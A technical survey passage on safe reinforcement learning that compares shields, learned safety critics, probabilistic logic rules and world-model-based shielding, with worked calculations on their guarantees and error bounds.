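The simplest case has K machines, of which M sometimes cause damage. The agent picks machines at random and discards each one the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a harmless machine, and each faulty machine causes damage only once. If faulty machine a causes damage with probability μ_a per use, the agent's expected total uses of faulty machines are at most the sum of 1/μ_a over those machines. With ten machines, three of which fail 10% of the time, the bound is 30 uses. If the agent picks evenly among the remaining machines, it finds all three faulty ones within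 127 rounds on average.

When actions have delayed consequences, the learner also has to trace damage back to the action that made it inevitable. Castellano and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every unsafe state-action pair in a finite expected number of steps. The number of unsafe events during learning depends on how long the damage takes to appear.

One accident per fault may be acceptable for a robot that drops parcels, but not for a chemical plant. Rare faults, such as a valve that sticks once in a million openings, also go undetected for a long time.

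### Learning before the real task

A critic can also learn somewhere else first. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one in a setting where failures do little harm, then use it to restrict the learner on a new task. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the next state s′ and the policy's next action a′. This resembles Q-learning with accidents in place of rewards, and the result is a discounted probability of failure. The shield removes every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

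The critic's estimate of an action's danger depends on how the agent behaves afterward. If the training data come from a reckless policy, even a careful action looks dangerous because reckless ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already restricts the agent's actions. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robotic hand, the method led to substantially fewer failures on new tasks than standard methods.

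Training the critic beforehand can prevent violations on the real task, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the critic still needs information about unsafe actions before that task starts. If the information comes from a simulator, the simulator is a model and its errors carry over to the critic. If it comes from a slow-moving robot or accident records, the violations happened before the real task.

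Other papers from the same year varied the design. *Recovery RL* (2020) first trains the critic on existing data, then hands control to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses deliberately cautious estimates and proves an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. More recently, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict safety over a fixed number of future steps and changes the learner's action as little as possible to meet the critic's safety condition.

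### A risk budget with a learned cost critic

In October 2025, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli combined a critic with the kind of risk budget that earlier shields used with a known model. Their method, *ProSh*, limits the expected total cost of a run, where a step might cost 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ makes later costs count for slightly less.

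Each state carries a budget x, the expected cost still allowed. The learner proposes a probability for each action and a budget y for what follows it. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the lowest cost achievable after action a. The shield then works in three steps:

1. It raises any budget y that is below the critic's estimate for that action to the estimate.
2. It computes Y, the average of these budgets weighted by the action probabilities. If γY is at most x, the proposal passes.
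3. Otherwise, it mixes the proposal with the action that has the lowest estimated cost, q, and takes that action with probability λ.

The shield uses the smallest λ for which the mixture fits the budget:

λ = (γY − x) / (γY − γq)

If even the safest known action appears to exceed the budget, the shield always takes that action.

In the paper's example, one action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, another has a cost and reward of 0, and the cost limit is 0.5, with no discounting. If the learner always proposes the first action, then Y is 1, q is 0 and λ is 0.5, so the shield lets the learner take it half the time. This is the best policy within the limit, but half of the runs have a cost of twice the limit. A classic shield would always block the first action.

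### What the bound is worth

Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. If the initial budget x₀ is large enough for the critic's own estimate, *ProSh* guarantees that the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The second term arises because the critic's estimates for successive states can disagree by up to 2Δ at each step, and these errors add up over the run. The proof in the appendix has x₀/γ in place of x₀, which makes little difference when γ is close to 1.

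In the experiments γ is 0.995, so the second term is 400 times the critic's error. With a limit of 10 and an error of 0.1, the guarantee allows an expected cost of about 50. To keep the excess below 1, the error must be below 0.0025 everywhere. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so with the same limit the bound rules out no policy once the error reaches about 0.48.

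Exploration adds another term. If the learner takes an arbitrary action with probability ξ at each step, and a step costs at most 1, the bound rises by

ξ / ((1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ))

which is about 134 for a ξ of 1%. The paper suggests lowering the initial budget to compensate, but that is impossible when the limit is 10. In the experiments, the program instead added a small random disturbance to every action.

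The bound holds from the first training step, but Δ is likely to be large then, because the critic has seen almost no data. If the critic is a table of values, its error shrinks to zero with enough exploration, which includes trying dangerous actions. The paper also cites convergence results for neural networks under special conditions. It suggests that a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy could make early training safe, but leaves this to future work.

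The experiments used six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and compared the method with five others. One of these, PPO-Saute, tracks each run's remaining budget and changes the reward accordingly.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost with the shield | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner with a speed limit | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Another method performed about as well |
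| One-legged hopper with a speed limit | 10 | Below the limit throughout | PPO-Saute was also safe and earned more |
| Simple robot driving in a circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | PPO-Saute was also safe but earned less |
| Car driving in a circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | PPO-Saute was also safe but earned less |
| Simple robot reaching a goal | 5 | Below the limit on average | PPO-Saute was safer but earned almost nothing |
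| Car reaching a goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but above it within one standard deviation | PPO-Saute was safer but earned almost nothing |

These are good results for a method that starts without a model. The low costs apply only to these six tasks and aren't evidence about the size of Δ, so they can't show that the bound would be useful on other tasks.

The proof that the shield permits a nearly optimal policy covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one possible outcome. With a known model, the shield can use the transition probabilities to let the learner save its budget for the outcomes where risk is most useful. Without those probabilities, *ProSh* gives every outcome the same surplus budget above that outcome's estimated minimum cost. A drone that might drift into an open area or a narrow passage therefore cannot save its surplus for the passage.

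### Rules for the next step

A third way around a full world model is to write rules that cover only the next step. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. Neural networks turn sensor readings into probabilities of facts, such as an obstacle ahead, and the rules turn these into P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the policy π to

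π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

where the denominator is the average safety of the original policy.

In the paper's example, a car has an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the policy accelerates half the time and all its other actions are safe, the probability of a safe step is 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 22%, which raises the probability of a safe step to 84%.

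Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original one, according to the rules. The new average safety is the average of P(safe | s, a)² divided by the average of P(safe | s, a), which is never lower than the old average. The car still accelerates towards a likely obstacle more than a fifth of the time, so during training the method also penalizes policies with low average safety.

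They compared the method with an unshielded learner and with a shield like that of Hunt and colleagues, which has to round each reading to "obstacle" or "no obstacle". In three games with noisy sensors, the new method had 51% fewer violations than the unshielded learner and 25% fewer than the rounding shield. In a car-racing game, the rounding shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's inertia, so the rules could not identify when it was already too late to turn. Alshiekh and colleagues use the same problem, in their example of the car and the cliff, to argue for planning ahead.

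Rules can cover more steps ahead, but the computation required rises steeply. The table gives results for a version of *Pac-Man*, with violations normalized.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of the compiled program | Time per evaluation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not measured |

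### Extending the rules with a critic

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, keep the one-step rules and let a critic learn the longer-term consequences. Their agent chooses among options, which are fixed behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of option o from state s is

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))]

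where β(s′) is the probability that the option ends on reaching s′. If the first two steps of a drive are safe and the third is safe with probability 0.1, the whole option has a safety of 0.1. The shield can therefore discourage it at the intersection, while a one-step shield would react only beside the pedestrian. The critic learns these values from observed transitions, and the shield reweights the options with the same formula as before.

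The experiments, published in November 2026, ran each method ten times in a simulated city. On a large map, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours, and a military zone is always forbidden. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded learner using the same options, and 83% fewer than a constrained learner. These were the only two comparison methods that consistently reached the goal. The constrained learner had about 770 violations in its tuning runs, so an 83% reduction would still leave about 130. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero, but it needs earlier experience to learn from.

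An experiment on a smaller map tests delayed consequences more directly. With probability 0.3, the simulator makes the agent repeat its last move instead of the one it chose. Under the one-step rules, stopping always counts as safe, but here a stop command can fail. The new shield reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and by 98% when it learned beforehand.

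The results show that a critic can make up for some of what the rules leave out, but they depend on noise-free sensors and on options that the designers supplied. The critic's estimate covers only the time until an option ends, so by the formula, a drive that ends safely at an intersection with only dangerous exits still counts as safe.

The program's rules also include some dynamics. Facts such as "moving left leads to the cell on the left" form a very small world model. Yang and colleagues call their method model-based, although it doesn't need a full model of the environment.

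### Is a critic a world model?

A world model predicts what would happen next, whereas a critic outputs only a number. If a critic for the tank assigns a high risk to opening the valve at 97 litres, the inflow could be 2 litres per second or 3. Many different tanks would produce the same risk estimate, so the critic cannot be used to work out the next water level and is not a world model by the definition used here.

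A safety critic differs from a model partly in how much information it contains. If a program had a separate critic for every state s′, each estimating the probability of being in s′ one step later, the critics would together contain the whole transition function. A single safety critic estimates one quantity for one specification, often based on one policy being followed afterwards.

This matters when the specification changes. Suppose the tank's owner finds a crack and the level must now stay at or below 80 litres. With the abstraction, an engineer changes one number and recomputes the shield, which then blocks the valve from opening above 74 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield for the tank in less than a second. Pranger and Könighofer's library also computes a shield from a model and a safety property before training, so a new property requires only a new computation.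 A learned model has the same advantage, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* already recomputes its shield regularly during training.

A critic trained on overflows at 100 litres doesn't estimate the risk of reaching 80, so it must be retrained. If the program has logged every transition, it can mark levels above 80 as unsafe and train a new critic without any new accidents. The log then serves as a model, since it records which states followed which actions. A stricter limit is easier to handle in *ProSh*, where the critic estimates the lowest possible cost regardless of the limit and only the initial budget has to be reduced. In the city simulation, a programmer can add a forbidden zone to the one-step rules immediately, but the critic for longer drives still has to learn the zone's effects.

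### What an outsider can check

These methods also guarantee different things. A classic shield rules out every violation if its premises hold. *ProSh* guarantees a limit on average cost, but the limit depends on an unknown error. The one-step logic shield guarantees an improvement over the original policy, as judged by the shield's own rules, but no particular level of safety.

An outsider can read and test the tank's abstraction, since one measured inflow of 3 litres per second would refute its bound of 2. They can also read one-step rules, but not the networks that supply the rules' probabilities. A critic's estimate is harder to refute. If it predicts a cost of 2 and a run's cost is 7, the critic may be wrong or the run may have been unlucky, so the outsider has to compare averages over many runs.

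Such tests cover only the situations that occur in them, but the bound in *ProSh* depends on the largest error in any situation. An auditor could also test whether the estimates are consistent with each other. The lowest cost after an action should equal its immediate cost plus the discounted average of the lowest costs from the states that follow. Checking this for every state and action requires the probabilities of those next states, which make up the transition model that the critic was meant to replace.

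## Agents that have a world model of their own

DreamerV3, a widely used learning program, builds a world model from images and trains its policy entirely on experience simulated in that model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a shield that uses the same model. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* gives the shield a model separate from the agent's. The later *RECREG*, also by Goodall and Belardinelli, has a model-free mode, in which a Q-learner works with a safety critic and no part of the system predicts the next state. Together with the water tank, these systems cover the five possible arrangements.

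| Where the world model is | Example | What a safety proof could use | Whose error would defeat the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | *RECREG* in its model-free mode | The critic's risk estimates, once they have converged | The critic's |
| In the agent only | DreamerV3 without a shield | The agent's model, plus a proof about its policy | The agent's model's or the policy's |
| In the shield only | The water tank's Q-learner with a classic shield | The abstraction | The abstraction's |
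| Separate models in both | The predictive shield for Dyna-Q | The shield's model and a fallback controller | The shield's model's or the controller's |
| One model shared by both | Approximate model-based shielding with DreamerV3 | A bound on the shared model's error, plus a reliable backup policy | The shared model's or the backup policy's |

A proof for an unshielded agent has to cover the policy because nothing outside the agent can block its actions. The proof for *RECREG*'s model-free mode applies only after the critic has converged. It also assumes that the risk of an unsafe action shows up within a fixed number of steps.

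### Why planning with a learned model gives no guarantee

An agent can use a world model to generate simulated experience during training or to compare possible actions when it makes a decision. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that planning at decision time lets the agent adapt instantly to new goals but exposes it to the model's errors at every step.

Developers typically fit a model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. This favours accuracy on average, so rare accidents have little influence on the fit. A model may also learn to predict rewards, but the features that help with this need not be the ones that matter for safety.

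Optimisation makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner compares ten routes, each with a true crash risk of 5%, and estimates each risk from 20 recorded flights. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 99% chance that at least one route has no recorded crashes. The planner picks such a route and estimates its risk as zero, although the true risk is 5%.

Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy can find transitions that the model misestimates and use them to get high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that learned models are uncertain where data are scarce and that, unlike in model-free learning, trial and error does not correct the resulting errors. A Q-learner that overestimates the value of a route will fly it and correct the estimate from the result, whereas a policy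 that trains only in simulation can keep exploiting the error until deployment.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, using three training seeds and ten test episodes for each. The differences were probably small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Replanning can correct errors such as a drone drifting off course, but it can't undo a collision. Accurate reward predictions in 30 episodes are also weak evidence about rare accidents.

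### A shield that runs on the agent's model

In approximate model-based shielding, a person supplies only a rule for labelling states as safe or unsafe. Goodall and Belardinelli extend DreamerV3's world model to predict the cost of unsafe states. Inside this model they train two policies: a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises cost. They also train safety critics to estimate the costs that lie beyond the end of a simulation. In their first experiments, the shield worked as follows:

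1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program simulates 512 futures, each of which starts with that action and follows the task policy for a total of 15 steps.
3. The critics extend the check to 30 steps.
4. If at least 99% of the futures contain no violation, the action passes. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

The designers accept a 10% risk of a violation within the lookahead. They require 99% of futures to be safe, instead of 90%, because they allow for an error ε of 9 percentage points in the estimate.

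Goodall and Belardinelli prove when this allowance is enough. Let n be the number of steps checked. In every state, the model's probability for any set of next states must be within ε/n of the true one. The estimated risk is then within ε of the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number m of simulated futures satisfies

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

With ε at 0.09 and n at 30, the model's error must be no more than 0.003 in every state. Even with a model that accurate, 512 futures guarantee only about 75% confidence in each check, and 99% would take about 1,300. More computing power can supply the extra futures, but it won't make the model more accurate. The paper gives a formula for the number of trials needed by a learner that estimates transitions by counting. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, the formula gives more than 11 million trials of each action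 in a given state to reach an error of 0.003 with 95% confidence. That number is probably much higher than necessary, but no formula of this kind covers DreamerV3's neural networks.

DreamerV3's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error only on the experience it has recorded, whereas the theorem requires the model to be accurate in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that accuracy may be needed only in the states relevant to safety. However, a well-shielded agent rarely visits the most dangerous of those states, so it records little experience of them. The guarantee also depends on the backup policy, which is trained from scratch, so there are few guarantees early in training.

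They tested the method on five Atari games and compared it with DreamerV3 plus an adjustable penalty for violations. They trained each method once per game, for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 alone | Violations, with penalty | Violations, with shield | Best score, DreamerV3 alone | Best score, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
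| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% to 97%, and scores often rose because avoiding hits also helps an agent win. But the number of remaining violations was far from zero. In *Enduro*, a car-racing game, the model-free learner Rainbow had only 108,000 violations without a shield.

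*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) reports a further problem with the method in simulated robots that steer by camera. The task policy kept heading for the goal through a forbidden area, and the shield kept overriding it by braking. The remedy was to penalise the task policy for predicted costs as well. On three tasks with five runs each, the shield with a simple penalty had between 43% and 63% fewer violations than DreamerV3 with a penalty alone. It also earned less reward on all three tasks, for example 10.6 against 15.8 on the hardest.

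This shield estimates what will happen if the task policy keeps acting, whereas *RECREG* assumes that the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. *RECREG* can therefore permit bolder actions. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it in *Seaquest* with two specifications, one of which requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five runs for each specification, *RECREG* earned more reward than the earlier shield and the penalty method while keeping violations low. The theory still requires a suitably accurate model.

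### One model for safety and another for reward

Dyna-Q is a Q-learner that also records transitions in a model and learns from simulated steps between real ones. The predictive shield's safety proof does not use this learner's model, M. Safety depends on a second model, F, which lists the possible next states for each action, and on a fallback controller that can keep the agent safe from its starting state. The paper assumes the designer supplies both.

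Before each move, the program uses F to check whether the learned policy would stay safe over a short horizon of N steps. If not, it copies the Q-values of the nearby states and updates the copy with simulated experience from M. During the simulation, the shield replaces every unsafe action, so the updated values show which safe route earns the most reward. The agent then chooses a move from the updated copy, and the program checks that move against F before the agent makes it.

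The safety theorem depends only on this last check, so an error in M may send the agent on a detour but cannot make it collide. The paper defines F as containing exactly the possible transitions, although extra ones would not affect safety. Finding the best route also requires a complete M, a long enough horizon and an environment that doesn't change.

The experiments used small grids that differed between training and testing. In the first, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent hit them. With a simple shield that replaces unsafe moves with stopping, it stood still forever. With the predictive shield, the agent got stuck in a loop when N was 0. When N was 1, it reached the goal by routes on average 6% longer than the shortest. Raising N to 2 cut this to 5% but increased computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

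In the second grid, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. Retrained Dyna-Q took 35% more steps than necessary because it had learned to go around. The predictive shield with N = 1 took 6% more. The simple shield did best here because it made the agent wait at the gate until it opened. However, it would also have kept the agent waiting at a gate that never opened.

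The paper describes the approach as robust to changes between training and deployment. This is true of changes that make M outdated, but in both tests the shield had correct information about the current obstacles. If F had been as outdated as M, the shield would have approved the old route and the agent would have crashed. Moving obstacles are harder, because F must allow for everywhere they might go. According to the paper, an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

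### Shared and independent errors

When the agent and the shield share one model, nobody has to write an abstraction of a game that the agent receives only as images, and the data that improve the agent's predictions also improve the shield's. Simulating in a compact learned model also takes less computation, so the shield can look further ahead. An earlier shield for Atari games searched possible paths in an exact simulator, and looking even five steps ahead took a lot of computation.

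Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues for making the agent's own world model suitable for formal verification. The policy would act on the same representation that the verifier analyses, and both would adapt as the environment changes. Checking a policy only after training fails when goals and surroundings keep changing. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not report a working system.

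The main danger is that a verifier can approve an unsafe action because the world model is wrong, as Delgrange's example also shows. A warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a rarely used shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data contain no forklifts there. This error makes the shortcut attractive to the robot, and a verifier that relies on the same prediction will approve it. Delgrange proposes that the model also estimate its own reliability, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. That helps if the estimate reflects the lack of data, but the estimate is also learned and can be wrong.

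A small calculation shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose a robot can take a long, safe route or any of ten dangerous shortcuts. Its model has a 10% chance of mistaking each shortcut for safe, independently of the others. The planner proposes the shortcuts that look safe to it, one at a time, until the shield approves one.

- If the shield uses the same model, it approves the first proposal. The robot takes a dangerous shortcut with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, just as it would without a shield.
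- If the shield has its own model with the same error rate but independent errors, each shortcut passes both tests with probability 1%. The risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.
- If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same records, the risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

Separate models therefore help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and two networks trained on the same forklift-free data may well make the same mistake. A conservative abstraction that assumes a forklift could be anywhere would block all ten shortcuts, but it would also block some harmless ones.

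The calculation assumes that the planner already avoids whatever its model predicts to be dangerous. The task policy in the Atari experiments was trained only for reward, so a check with the same model could still catch many dangers that the policy had not learned to avoid. Sharing the model doesn't weaken the theorem behind that shield either, because the bound on the risk estimate holds for any action the agent proposes if the model is accurate enough in every state. An independent model matters when the shared one is not accurate enough in some states, because an agent that optimises against the shared model will tend to find those states.

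### Does a capable model-free agent contain a model anyway?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that any sufficiently capable agent must know how its environment works. One might therefore object that the distinction between model-free and model-based agents is superficial. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that its transition probabilities are fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that, for every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

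Anyone who can question such an agent can then estimate the probability p that an action a in state s leads to state s′. The questioner offers a choice between two goals, each of which starts with a different first move. In one, the agent must try a in s many times and land in s′ at most k times. In the other, it must land there more than k times. A competent agent goes for the likelier goal, so its first move reveals which one that is. As k increases, the agent's choice switches near the expected number of landings, and this gives an estimate of p. The error is at most

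√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

So the policy contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the transition function. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states, and it recovered the transitions with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments that hide part of the state.

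The theorem does not cover every model-free learner. It does not apply to the water tank's Q-learner, which pursues a single reward and cannot accept other goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They stress that the theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

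For safety, the size of the error matters more. If an agent with δ = 0.1 handles goals with 101 sub-goals, the bound allows an error of 3.2 percentage points for wind that displaces a drone 5% of the time. The drone's probabilistic shield would need an error of at most 0.15 percentage points, which the bound guarantees only if the agent is equally competent at goals with about 47,000 sub-goals. For a valve that sticks once in a million openings, the first agent's error could be 150 times the true probability. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent need not learn such rare transitions.

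The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also excludes irreversible harm, such as a drone that never flies again after a crash. To establish δ, someone must compare the agent with the best possible agent, which in general requires the transition probabilities that the method is supposed to recover.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and the plans they decoded improved when the agent had extra time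 to compute.

Bush and colleagues then altered the agent's internal activity to favour a longer route. The agent walked the longer way in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box the longer way in 56% to 81%, depending on which network layer they altered. With random alterations, it did so in at most 34% of trials for walking and 32% for pushing. This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans internally and acts on them.

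The Sokoban probing results are weaker evidence for a model that a shield could use. The probes decode what the agent expects to do and how the boxes will move as a result, but a shield must also predict the effects of actions the agent does not intend. The decoded plans often had flaws, such as a missing step. Sokoban also has no randomness. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

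A safety proof needs a premise that someone can state and support with evidence. An agent's implicit model might be accurate, but nobody can compare its predictions with the inflow of a real tank until someone extracts it, and further training may change it. Richens and colleagues hope extraction will make capable agents safer, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. A shield could use such a model once someone had checked it. But if the agent acts consistently on a false model of its environment, the method recovers that false model, and a shield that used it would share the agent's errors.

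### Is the combined system model-based?

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues call their algorithm model-based because it learns an approximation of the MDP while the agent explores. They add that its learning component is Q-learning, which is model-free, and that most other learning algorithms could replace it. Both labels are correct because the system learns a transition model but only the shield uses it.

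A single label for the whole system hides this difference. Under the definition that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues use, an unshielded DreamerV3 is also model-based, but its model provides no safety guarantee. The water tank's classic shield does provide a guarantee, although the tank's learner is model-free. *RECREG* is even harder to classify because, in small environments, the same Q-learner can work with a shield that is given the transition probabilities, one that estimates them by counting, or one that relies on a critic. The learner is model-free in all three cases, but trusting the system requires different evidence in each.
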